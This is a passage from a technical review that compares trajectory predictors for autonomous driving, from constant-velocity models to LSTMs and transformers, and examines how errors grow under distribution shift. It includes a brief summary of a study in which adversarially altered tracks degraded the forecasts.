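ADE on recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score. With the sophisticated planner, cars even tended to drive better when their predictors were less accurate on that data. ADE measured in the simulator while each predictor was in use correlated much more strongly with the driving score. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to a "dynamics gap", because a recording doesn't contain other drivers' responses to the car that uses the predictor. They calculate that this gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between recorded accuracy and driving for the simple planner and 70.3% for the sophisticated one.

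Those percentages are less precise than they look. For the simple planner, the total mismatch is 1.00 in units of correlation. The dynamics gap accounts for 0.77 of it and allowing for multiple candidate paths accounts for 0.70, so the effects overlap. If the total is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the remaining correlation for the sophisticated planner is only about −0.5, across eight predictors. The finding that accuracy on recorded data failed to predict driving performance is better supported than the explanation for it.

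Computing time also mattered. Tran and colleagues varied the time available for planning by slowing the simulator down. These are the driving scores with the sophisticated planner, where higher is better.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | One-tenth speed | One-thirtieth speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
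| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 14 ms | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |

The LSTM outperformed the constant-velocity model only when the planner had 30 times as long to plan. Ten milliseconds is fast for one forecast, but this planner uses many forecasts before it acts. The delay would matter much less for a planner that needs only one.

Zabolotnii and colleagues tested pedestrian predictors inside Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that runs on a Lexus in Tartu, Estonia. They replayed 18 recordings of raw sensor data, lasting 4 hours and 15 minutes, so the predictors received tracks from the car's own detection and tracking software. They compared four learned models, already trained on other datasets, with a constant-velocity model at forecasting 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives the errors in metres next to the published results on the ETH and UCY recordings.

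| Predictor | Published minADE, best of 20 | In the driving system, one path | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity (always one path) | 0.52 | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 0.29 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 0.18 | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 0.17 | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | – | 2.59 | 1.91 | – |

In the published figures, GATraj's error is a third of the constant-velocity model's. When each model supplies only one path in the driving system, GATraj's error is 17% higher than constant velocity's, and no learned model has a lower error than constant velocity. This comparison is somewhat unfair to PECNet and SGNet, which don't rank their candidate paths, so their single path was drawn at random. GATraj's single path was the one it ranked most probable.

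The study shows that a published ranking may not hold in a real system, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The learned models were tested in a new city with noisier tracks and a smaller K all at once, and Tartu has many pedestrians who stand still, which favors the constant-velocity model. Zabolotnii and colleagues call their measure dynamic ADE, after Tran and colleagues, but pedestrians in a replay can't react to the car, so the measure leaves out the dynamics gap. They also measured only forecasting error, not how well the car drove.

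*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) measured driving outcomes as well as prediction error. It paired several predictors with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving logs. The simpler planner used only the most probable path for each road user, while the other kept contingency plans for several paths. Even with the true future as the forecast, the simpler planner collided in 12% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2%. The contingency planner collided in 8% of scenes when it used the full transformer MTR and in 2% when it used a version with 86% fewer parameters, although the smaller version was slightly less accurate on test data (a minADE of 0.64 metres against 0.60).

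With 50 scenes, that is one collision against four, which could easily be chance. The wider pattern is more convincing. With the contingency planner, driving quality held up until the ADE reached about 1.3 metres, and only the crude kinematic predictors clearly did worse. Once predictions are accurate enough, the planner seems to matter more than reducing the error by a few more centimetres. The other road users in this test followed their recorded paths, so the dynamics gap can't be the only reason that prediction accuracy and driving quality don't always match.

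Another possible reason is that forecasts can change abruptly from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the simple planner drove worse with predictors whose successive forecasts were inconsistent, since it had to keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance. The two studies used different planners, so both findings may be correct.

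Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for models that plan a path for their own car. Across seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop score. (The seven pairs of values they list give −0.14.) With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. A different open-loop score had a much stronger correlation with closed-loop score, 0.90 across eight models. It combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, and does not use displacement error.

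*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* provides the main evidence on the other side. Its models share one design and differ mainly in size and amount of training. As training compute increased, displacement errors fell, and fine-tuned versions had fewer failures when driving in simulation. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that closed-loop measures, including collisions, improved with more training data, although one type of model levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

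The Waymo report suggests that earlier studies found no link because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. This is plausible, and it would make displacement error a reasonable guide to progress within one family of models but a poor one for choosing between an LSTM and a constant-velocity model. Part of the link the report found also comes from how it defines failure. A run fails if the car collides or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so driving more like the human improves both scores. Like Wang and colleagues, both studies tested models that drive the car themselves, not predictors that supply a separate planner.

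### Reporting errors for a guarantee

A safety guarantee requires the distribution of errors in the forecasts that the planner uses, so a report should score those forecasts. If the planner uses the most probable path, the relevant error is the error of that path, not minADE. The report should also give the formula, the horizon and the time step, since "ADE" alone could mean three different things.

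Upper quantiles of the error are more useful than its mean, both at each time step and for the largest error along a path. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports displacement errors and collision rates at every half second up to 6 seconds, which shows when a forecast starts to fail. Signed errors along and across the road would also show whether a predictor tends to place cars too far ahead or too far back.

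Estimating high quantiles of the error requires a lot of independent data. If 300 independent tracks contain no error above the margin, an engineer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1%. The report should count tracks, not time steps or overlapping windows, and exclude tracks used for training. It should also count braking, turning and cutting in separately, because a thousand tracks with only five braking cars provide almost no evidence about errors during braking.

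Chance may also affect a model's score on a single test set. Schumann and colleagues split Argoverse 2 into nine parts and trained each model nine times, each time on eight parts, then tested it on the remaining one. FJMP appeared to be the best model at forecasting whole scenes on the standard test set, but its results varied so much across the nine splits that it could rank above or below Wayformer.

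Finally, the report should state where and when the recordings were made, whether the tracks came from the car's own sensors or from cleaned data, and who or what was driving the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing both on real logs and in a simulator where other road users react to the car, because a log contains only the situations the original driver got into. If engineers change the planner, they should measure the errors again, even if the predictor and the streets are the same.

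## How the models compare when conditions do not change

When test conditions resemble the training data, the published differences between learned predictors are mostly small, and a constant-velocity model predicts pedestrian motion about as well as many of these predictors do. Recurrent networks have a clearer advantage in dense traffic, where they can use the positions of neighbouring cars. No study seems to have tested all four kinds of model on the same moving agents, so it is unknown how ARIMA and SVMs would rank against recurrent networks.

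Few of these comparisons keep conditions exactly the same between training and testing. Some studies come close by randomly splitting one set of recordings into training and test data. The common pedestrian benchmarks hold out whole scenes for testing, so they include a mild shift.

### An SVM and an LSTM on the same highways

Rákos, Aradi and Bécsi (2020), in *Lane Change Prediction Using Gaussian Classification, Support Vector Classification and Neural Network*, compared an SVM and an LSTM on the NGSIM recordings from US 101 and Interstate 80. Each model classified short stretches of driving as left lane changes, right lane changes or lane keeping. The SVM received only the car's sideways movement from frame to frame. They tested three sets of inputs for the LSTM, a small network with seven hidden units.

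| Model | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Sideways movement | F1 of 0.78 (left), 0.68 (keep), 0.64 (right) |
| LSTM | Sideways movement, speed, acceleration | Accuracy of about 0.76 at most |
| LSTM | Sideways movement, position along the road | Accuracy of about 0.86 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it is not directly comparable with accuracy. Rákos and colleagues judge the SVM about equal to the LSTM that received speed and acceleration. Only the LSTM that received the car's position along the road did clearly better. The SVM never had that input, so the comparison doesn't show that the LSTM's memory helped.

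The position probably helped because the recorded stretch of US 101 has an on-ramp and an off-ramp, and drivers change lanes more often near them. A series of positions also contains information about speed, but giving the network speed directly had not produced the same gain, so location is the likelier explanation. A network that has learned where drivers change lanes on one stretch of highway will score well there but may predict poorly on another.

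### Recurrent networks on pedestrian tracks

*Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Learning-based Approaches* (2019) ranks six learned models on one public dataset. An encoder-decoder network came first, followed by the same design with attention, a character-based LSTM, a plain LSTM, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that forecasts from similar past examples) and a combination of the plain LSTM and the Gaussian process. The encoder-decoder's mean and final errors were below 15 centimetres at 1 second in normal scenarios. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves mostly in a straight line over that time. None of the six is a constant-velocity model, so the ranking gives little evidence of whether the task needed learning.

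*An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark* (Becker, Hug and colleagues, 2018) includes a straight-line baseline. TrajNet combines several pedestrian datasets and uses the standard protocol, in which models observe 8 positions and forecast the next 12. The test holds out whole recordings, but the training and test data still come mostly from the same source. The Stanford Drone Dataset, filmed from above a university campus, supplies about three-quarters of the training pedestrians and more than four-fifths of the test pedestrians.

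| Predictor | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| RED (LSTM encoder, tuned) | 0.364 | 1.229 |
| Social forces (hand-built, best version) | 0.371 | 1.266 |
| Simple recurrent encoder | 0.377 | 1.276 |
| Recurrent encoder and decoder | 0.390 | 1.331 |
| Linear network, displacements as input | 0.407 | 1.384 |
| Straight line | 0.429 | 1.359 |
| Linear network, positions as input | 0.491 | 1.592 |
| Social LSTM (best version) | 0.675 | 2.098 |

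RED, the recurrent baseline that Becker and colleagues proposed, encodes the observed displacements with an LSTM and then outputs the whole future path at once. Its ADE was 15%, or 6.5 centimetres, lower than the straight line's. The social force model, whose equations date from the 1990s, treats pedestrians as attracted to their goals and repelled by each other. Its ADE was within 2% of RED's.

RED's small lead over the simple recurrent encoder can't be credited to the LSTM cell alone, because Becker and colleagues also tuned RED more finely and trained it to forecast smoothed paths. They conclude that models given only one person's track are close to the best accuracy possible on this benchmark, since the observed positions don't show that someone is about to turn.

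de Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents*, split their data at random ten times, which is the cleanest same-source test of the group. They compared RED with a transformer, two generative networks (a GAN and a VAE) and a map of dynamics. The map records the speeds and directions usual in each part of a space, and the method uses it to adjust a constant-velocity forecast. One dataset, THÖR-MAGNI, shows people at work in a mock-up of an industrial site. The other is the Stanford data, where errors are in pixels.

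| Predictor | ADE indoors (m) | Same, given the person's role | ADE at Stanford (px) | Same, given the agent's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED (LSTM) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 34.0 | 34.1 |
| Transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| VAE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 36.9 | 36.2 |
| GAN | 0.81 | 0.78 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Map of dynamics | 0.87 | 0.80 | 34.6 | 34.2 |

Each model was trained on 90% of the data and scored on its most likely path. Indoors, the LSTM's and the transformer's errors differ by 2 centimetres, about as much as either model's error varied between random splits of the data. Giving the transformer information about whether a person was carrying a box or visiting alone reduced its error by more than 2 centimetres.

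The models' ranking depended on the amount of training data. With 10% of the indoor data for training, the map that included people's roles had a lower ADE than the LSTM and the transformer in the two scenarios tested, but it did worse than them when data were plentiful. A robot in its first days at a new site also has little data. The Stanford test provides almost no evidence of how well any of the models predicts cars, because cars made up 1.1% of the examples and RED's error on them was 8.4 pixels with a standard deviation of 7.5 between splits.

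### The constant-velocity result

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues compared a constant velocity model with neural networks in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (2019). They used the ETH and UCY recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. Like Alahi and colleagues, they followed the standard pedestrian protocol, training each network on four scenes and testing it on the fifth. SR-LSTM in the table is an LSTM that refines its forecasts by passing information between pedestrians. The last column averages the published per-scene errors, excluding the Hotel scene.

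| Predictor | ADE, five scenes (m) | FDE, five scenes (m) | ADE, Hotel (m) | ADE, other four (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| RED | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.99 | 2.08 | 2.91 | 0.51 |

Constant velocity has the lowest average error, but its lead over RED comes almost entirely from the Hotel scene. The two are level on the other four scenes. Hotel has the same effect when comparing models that return several paths. Schöller and colleagues made a version of constant velocity that turns its forecast by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and scored only the best of 20 samples. Its ADE was 0.28 metres against 0.32 for Social GAN, but without Hotel both are about 0.30.

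Most people in Hotel walk vertically across the coordinate system, while most people in the other scenes walk horizontally, so Hotel is a covariate shift in the terms used here. Schöller and colleagues argue that the networks had learned the usual walking directions as an "environmental prior", even without a map. To test this, they replaced positions with displacements in the inputs, and the feed-forward network's ADE on Hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.45. When they also rotated the training tracks at random, it fell to 0.30, nearly as low as the constant-velocity model's.

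That explains the result on Hotel. Elsewhere, the networks failed to win despite having more information, partly because the longer history added nothing. The latest displacement had about 80% of the influence on RED's forecast, and cutting the history to that displacement alone changed RED's average ADE from 0.41 to 0.40 metres. A network given only the last displacement can hardly do better than a good rule for extending it.

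Information about neighbours didn't help either. RED's average ADE rose from 0.41 to 0.45 metres when it also received the past positions of the 12 nearest people, and it was 0.44 even with their true future positions. Schöller and colleagues infer that interactions are either unpredictable or have little effect on the average path. The second explanation seems safer. The study supplied the neighbours as a plain list of coordinates, and a network designed for interactions might have used them better. Averaging over all pedestrians also hides the few who swerve to avoid someone, whom a robot most needs to predict.

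### Richer scenes, longer horizons and later models

These recordings may be too easy, since tracks of people walking straight show little about how well a model predicts turns. Becker and colleagues found that a straight line explained, on average, 89% of the variation in one coordinate and 81% in the other across TrajNet's training tracks, some of which come from the same scenes as these recordings.

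Over longer horizons, people's destinations start to matter. The model in *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) predicts where a person will end up by learning the points at which people tend to change course. The true final location was among its predictions 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. This measure favors the learned model because it can predict several destinations, while constant velocity predicts only one. The gap is still large enough to suggest that learning how people move through a particular place helps a lot in forecasts beyond the next few seconds.

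Schöller and colleagues suggested that interactions between vehicles might be much more predictable than those between pedestrians, because roads are so structured. Deo and Trivedi's results on NGSIM are consistent with this, since most of their network's improvement over a constant-velocity model came from information about neighbouring cars.

A structured environment doesn't always favour learned models, though. *Incorporating Navigation Context into Inland Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2024) found that a constant-velocity model outperformed the paper's more sophisticated baselines when forecasting 5 minutes ahead. A loaded barge can't change speed or direction quickly, so 5 minutes may be a short horizon for a ship.

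Later pedestrian models such as SGNet and GATraj have published best-of-20 errors on ETH and UCY that are well below the 0.28 metres of constant-velocity forecasts with randomly varied directions. But that advantage disappeared when Zabolotnii and colleagues allowed each model only one predicted path in a driving system. The later models seem to be better at covering the possible futures, which helps a planner that prepares for several, but there is less evidence that they are better at predicting which one will happen.

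Robot builders still use simple motion models. For example, *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) assumes constant velocity when forecasting people on straight paths and constant rotation for people on circular paths.

### No joint test of all four

A literature search found no study that tests ARIMA, support vector regression, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM on the same moving agents. The closest is *AIS data-driven ship trajectory prediction modelling and analysis based on machine learning* (Li, Jiao and Yang, 2023), which compares twelve methods on ship tracks from three areas, including a busy archipelago and a port. The twelve include all of these models except ARIMA.

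Other work covers different pairs of models or different quantities. *Intelligent Trajectory Design for RIS-NOMA aided Multi-robot Communications* (2022) fits ARIMA and an LSTM to the same positions to combine their forecasts. *A Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM Model for Short-Term Vehicle Speed Prediction* also combines the two, but to forecast speed. *ST-AFN* compares ARIMA, support vector regression and an LSTM, but on the total traffic flow in each lane rather than one car's path.

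Rankings built from separate papers like these can mislead, though some researchers rely on them. *Deep Bidirectional and Unidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) left ARIMA out of a test on traffic speeds because earlier literature had placed it far behind other methods. Yet *Latent Space Model for Road Networks to Predict Time-Varying Traffic* (2016) found ARIMA more accurate than support vector regression on road traffic as long as less than 10% of the training data was missing. When more was missing, support vector regression was more accurate.

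### Why separate results do not combine

#### Inputs and tuning

The inputs can matter more than the model. In the tests by Schöller and colleagues, RED's average ADE was 0.79 metres with raw positions and 0.41 metres with displacements and random rotations. The network was the same, and the improvement is several times larger than the gap between RED and any of the models closest to it in accuracy. RED is itself an LSTM model, so a model listed as "LSTM" in a results table can have an error of 0.99 metres or 0.44, depending on its inputs and whether it feeds its forecasts back in.

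Differences in size and tuning can also affect which model does best. *Auto-Regressive Model with Exogenous Input--ARX--based traffic-flow prediction* (2024) reports that a simple recurrent network predicted traffic flow better than an LSTM when both had outside variables as inputs. But the simple network had 10 hidden units and the LSTM had 200, which might explain the result. Researchers also tend to tune the model they are proposing more carefully than its baselines.

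#### Amount of data and pooled fitting

More training data usually favours the larger model. Azari, Papapetrou and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction and Classification*, found that an LSTM generally beat ARIMA on mobile network traffic, especially with a long training series, but ARIMA came close to the best result in some conditions with less computation. Newer networks can likewise lose to an LSTM when examples are scarce. In *Towards Long-Horizon Vessel Trajectory and Destination Forecasting with Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), an LSTM trained on several thousand samples forecast ship movements 30 days ahead with a lower error than six more recent networks, though its average error was still 1,934 kilometres.

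An ARIMA model fitted to one person's track, like those of Hellbach and colleagues, uses far less data than an LSTM trained on thousands of tracks, so a difference in their errors could come from the model or from the data. A fair test would fit ARIMA both to single tracks and to the LSTM's full training set.

#### Sampling rate and the baseline itself

Even constant-velocity models differ in how they estimate velocity. Schöller and colleagues use the last displacement, *EnvShip* (2026) averages the last three, and Deo and Trivedi use a Kalman filter. The choice matters because any error in the velocity produces a position error that grows in proportion to the number of steps predicted.

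Suppose a pedestrian stands still and each measured coordinate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. For a forecast k steps ahead that uses the last displacement, the standard deviation of the error is

0.05 · √((1 + k)² + k²) metres.

If the velocity is the average of the last three displacements, k/3 replaces k. For predictions 4.8 seconds ahead, this gives the following standard deviations in each coordinate.

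| Sampling interval | Last displacement | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s (k = 12) | 0.9 m | 0.3 m |
| 0.1 s (k = 48) | 3.4 m | 1.2 m |

The person, the sensor and the model name are the same in all four cells. Errors in a real tracker are often correlated from one reading to the next, which would reduce the effect. Even so, a learned model that beats a constant-velocity model at ten readings a second may only be smoothing the noise better.

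#### Test data and horizon

Published errors for the constant-velocity model on ETH and UCY also differ. Schöller and colleagues report an ADE of 0.39 metres, while Zabolotnii and colleagues list 0.52. Some of the difference may arise because Schöller and colleagues kept tracks with as few as two future positions, and short futures are easier to forecast.

A model's error also depends on the dataset. *Vehicle trajectory prediction in top-view image sequences based on deep learning method* (2021) reports that Deo and Trivedi's convolutional pooling model had a root mean square error of 0.22 metres at 1 second and 3.27 metres at 5 seconds on highD, a set of German highway recordings. The 5-second error is about a metre lower than on NGSIM. The paper's own image-based model had a larger error at 1 second, 0.42 metres, but a smaller one at 5 seconds, 1.91 metres, so the better choice depends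 on how far ahead the planner needs predictions.

### Practical properties

The table below lists what individual studies used or measured, so the data column does not show the minimum each model needs. The times come from different computers. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Predictor | Data used | Computing time | Output | Horizon tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None for training | 1 ms per forecast (Tran and colleagues) | One path | 4.8 s (Schöller and colleagues) |
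| Autoregressive part of ARIMA | About 17 s of one track (Hellbach and colleagues) or 800,000 pooled records (Ma) | At most about 10 ms per forecast step (Hellbach and colleagues) | One path | 4 s (Ma) to 8.3 s (Hellbach and colleagues) |
| SVM classifier | 186 lane changes, including the test set (Izquierdo and colleagues) | – | Manoeuvre label | 1 to 4 s (Izquierdo and colleagues) |
| Support vector regression | The vehicle's last k positions (*Driving Path Stability in VANETs*) | Often criticised as costly (Li and colleagues) | One number per model | – |
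| Simple recurrent network | About 4,300 pedestrians (Becker and colleagues) | Generally trains faster than an LSTM (*Auto-Regressive Model with Exogenous Input--ARX--based traffic-flow prediction*) | One path | 4.8 s (Becker and colleagues) |
| LSTM | From 192 robot-arm trajectories (Zhao and colleagues) to over 6,000 vehicles (Altché and de La Fortelle) | 10 ms per forecast (Tran and colleagues) | One path, a distribution or a mixture | 4.8 s for pedestrians (Alahi and colleagues), up to 10 s on highways (Altché and de La Fortelle) |

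Unlike the other models, support vector regression needs an amount of computation per forecast that depends on the training set. With a Gaussian kernel, it compares the new history with every support vector, so a model with 10,000 support vectors does about a hundred times the work of one with 100. A recurrent network of a given size takes the same time per forecast however many tracks it was trained on.

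## How much error grows when conditions change

In published tests, moving a trained predictor to unfamiliar conditions usually raised its position errors by 10% to 200%. Nearly all of these tests used transformers or other recent networks, so the figures are only a rough guide for ARIMA, SVMs and recurrent networks. But concept shift sets a limit that follows from simple arithmetic and applies to every kind of predictor.

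### The same history, a different future

In the three-car example, the usual car and the braking car have identical histories, so a single-path predictor that uses only positions gives both the same forecast x̂. Two seconds later, the usual car is at 40 metres and the braking car is at 30, so the two errors add up to at least the distance between the cars:

|x̂ − 40| + |x̂ − 30| ≥ 10.

At least one of the errors is therefore 5 metres or more. A predictor that is exactly right about one car is 10 metres wrong about the other, whether it is an ARIMA model, an SVM, an LSTM or a transformer. Refitting the model to each car doesn't help, because the data from the two cars are identical.

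The average error depends on the share of cars that brake. Suppose 5% of cars with this history braked in the recordings, and 90% brake after the council puts up a stop sign.

| Forecast position at 2 s | Mean FDE if 5% brake | Mean FDE if 90% brake |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m (steady speed) | 0.5 m | 9 m |
| 35 m (midway) | 5 m | 5 m |
| 30 m (braking) | 9.5 m | 1 m |

The mean error of a predictor that learned the best forecast from the recordings rises from 0.5 to 9 metres, although the histories look exactly as they did before. A monitor that only compares new histories with the training data would not detect the change. Retraining on new recordings would reduce the error to 1 metre, but the choice among the four kinds of model makes no difference.

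More inputs may help. Brake lights would distinguish the two cars, and the position of the car in front or a map showing the new stop sign might too.

A wider forecast may help too. A region from 30 to 40 metres covers both a car that brakes and one that keeps its speed, but the planner can't use those 10 metres of road even when the car ahead keeps its speed. A list with one steady path and one braking path also covers both cases, but its 5% probability of braking would still be out of date.

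A braking car's history matches the usual car's until the braking car covers less distance in a time step. By then it has been braking for half a second, and the next car to reach the bend will have the same ambiguous history.

Studies on real recordings can't isolate this effect, because when researchers test a predictor in a new city, the histories, the roads and the drivers' habits all change together.

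### One dataset, split three ways

Navarro and colleagues came closest to changing one thing at a time. They took about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of US driving data, and split them in ways that created a distribution shift. Because every scene comes from the same source, differences in sensors or file formats can't explain the results.

Their method gives each scene a description, such as a score, and holds out about 15% of scenes at one extreme for testing. The models train on 70% of the scenes. The remaining 15% resemble the training scenes and show how well each model does in familiar conditions. Navarro and colleagues created three shifts in this way:

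- **Background agents.** Human annotators had marked which road users affected the self-driving car. The test scenes are those with the most irrelevant road users, and the researchers removed these from the input. Ideally, the forecasts should not change.
- **Safety relevance.** The test scenes are those with the highest risk scores, for example because several vehicles are about to cross the car's path.
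- **Road layout.** An algorithm converted each map into a graph and grouped similar graphs. The test scenes come from the most distinct groups, which are mostly long, straight roads.

Navarro and colleagues also split the data at random for comparison. They trained four transformers with 1.5 to 27 million parameters, and a small baseline that received only the track of the car it was forecasting. They describe the baseline as a two-layer encoder-decoder, which may or may not be an LSTM. The table gives each model's minFDE in metres, using six candidate paths, first on familiar scenes and then on test scenes.

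| Model | Random split | Background agents | Safety relevance | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track-only baseline | 10.6 to 10.7 | 11.4 to 12.8 | 11.0 to 11.3 | 8.0 to 7.7 |
| AutoBot | 2.5 to 2.5 | 2.6 to 3.3 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.3 to 4.3 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 3.8 to 4.1 | 3.9 to 4.6 |
| Wayformer | 2.3 to 2.3 | 2.4 to 2.9 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| MTR (reduced size) | 3.3 to 3.3 | 3.2 to 3.9 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 3.2 to 3.5 |
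| Mean of the percentage changes | +0.6% | +21% | +11% | +13% |

The 21% rise in error for background agents probably overstates the effect of removing them. The baseline's error also rose, by 12%, although it never receives other road users as input and so can't have been affected by their removal. The crowded scenes must have been harder to forecast, at least for that model.

The evidence of a shift is stronger for road layout. The baseline's final error fell by 5% on the held-out roads, so those roads seem easier for a model without a map. All four transformers did 8% to 37% worse there, which suggests that the transformers had learned something about the training roads that did not apply to the held-out roads.

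#### Percentages and metres

The track-only baseline's error grew by the smallest percentage under every shift, partly because it was so inaccurate to begin with. Its final error on the shifted scenes was between 7.7 and 12.8 metres, compared with 2.4 to 5.5 metres for the transformers. Under the background-agent shift, its error grew by 1.4 metres, more than any transformer's, but this was an increase of only 12%.

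Navarro and colleagues therefore score each model on quality, which compares its errors with the baseline's, and on stability, which compares them with its own errors under the random split. The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other. Wayformer comes first for quality and fourth for stability, while the baseline comes last for quality and first for stability. A planner has to keep its distance in metres, so absolute error better indicates which model is safer to use. The percentage increase in error better shows how much a model depends on its training conditions.

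#### Collisions

Predicted collisions did not always increase when position errors grew. Navarro and colleagues count a collision when a forecast path comes within 0.25 metres of the path another road user actually took, so their collision rate does not measure real crashes. Under the safety shift, the collision rate rose by an average of 26%, from 4.9% to 6.0% of scenes. Under the other two shifts, the average rate fell, although most position errors grew.

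AutoBot is another case where the percentage increase alone is misleading. Its collision rate rose by 45% under the safety shift, the largest increase of the five models, but was still the lowest at 3.2%. The baseline's rate was 5.3%, and those of the three larger transformers were 6.6% to 7.8%.

Each model was trained only once per split, so small differences may be due to chance. Even under the random split, the models' collision rates changed by 3% to 7% between the two sets of scenes. The 26% average rise is well above that, but a gap of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

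### From one dataset to another

The Waymo scenes all came from one company's recordings, so moving to another dataset usually means a larger shift. Changing datasets also makes growth in error harder to measure, because the new dataset may be more difficult. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a model trained on another dataset with the same model trained on the new one, testing both on the same scenes.

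#### American streets to German roundabouts

Schumann and colleagues made this comparison with Argoverse 2 and rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts filmed by drones. All the test scenes were from rounD and showed a car about to enter a roundabout, with another car already on it. The table gives minADE in metres for six candidate paths.

| Model | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Trained on Argoverse 2, then fine-tuned on rounD | Trained on rounD |
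|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 | 1.88 | 1.65 |
| FJMP | 5.81 | 2.61 | 2.02 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

Training on the wrong dataset multiplied the errors by between 1.8 and 3. It also changed the ranking of the four models. ADAPT came third when trained on rounD, but first when trained only on Argoverse 2. Fine-tuning (continuing to train an existing model on new data) removed most of the extra error with a twentieth of the usual training epochs.

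Although their predicted paths were metres off, the models trained only on Argoverse 2 still predicted well whether the driver would enter first or give way. They scored 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, almost the same as the models trained on rounD. A system that needs only the decision could therefore be affected much less by this shift than one that needs positions, provided it doesn't rely on the predicted probabilities, which were often poorly calibrated even after training on rounD.

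Schumann and colleagues also altered the tracks to make forecasts fail. AutoBot's minADE on rounD rose from 1.65 metres to about 14.5 metres, even with the alterations limited to 25 centimetres. They conclude that an attacker may not need access to the model in the car, because alterations designed against one model also worsened the forecasts of others. However, AutoBot's error was almost the same whether the limit was 25 centimetres or 1 metre, and whichever of the three attacked models the alterations targeted, so something else about the altered tracks may have caused much of the error. ADAPT's error rose far less, by about a third, when the alterations targeted it and could reach 1 metre.

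#### Between two American datasets

Error can rise a lot even when the training and test data come from the same continent. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. To make the datasets as similar as possible, Yao first gave both 5 seconds of history and removed map details that were not available in both.

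QCNet and FMAE represent tracks as sequences of points. Yao's models, EP-Q and EP-F, use polynomials for the tracks, the map and the forecast, so every forecast is a smooth curve with few coefficients. The table gives the FDE in metres at 4.1 seconds when each model predicts one path.

| Model | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on Argoverse 2 |
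|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.30 | 4.21 | 2.18 | 3.37 |
| FMAE | 2.46 | 4.07 | 2.32 | 4.34 |
| EP-F | 2.56 | 3.72 | 2.16 | 3.45 |
| EP-Q | 2.83 | 3.61 | 2.16 | 2.94 |

Training on the other dataset raised the error on the same test scenes by 28% to 87%. EP-Q was the least accurate model on Argoverse 2 when trained on that dataset, but the most accurate on each dataset when trained on the other.

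A likely reason is that a polynomial can't reproduce every quirk of how a dataset samples and records motion, which makes predictions somewhat less accurate on familiar data but less prone to error on other data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the Waymo training set was more than twice as large and the models differed in architecture. The advantage also depends on the measure. With six candidate paths, QCNet still had the lowest final error on Waymo data after training on Argoverse 2, at 1.02 metres against 1.15 for EP-Q.

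#### Predicting which datasets transfer

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tested whether engineers can anticipate such losses. They trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and evaluated it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs of training and test datasets.

They also trained a separate network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, z, and fitted a Gaussian distribution to the summaries from each dataset. They then measured the difference between a test dataset E and a training dataset T with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

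D(E‖T) = average over E of ln[e(z)/t(z)],

where e and t are the two fitted densities. The divergence is large if the test data contain many scenes of a kind that is rare in the training data.

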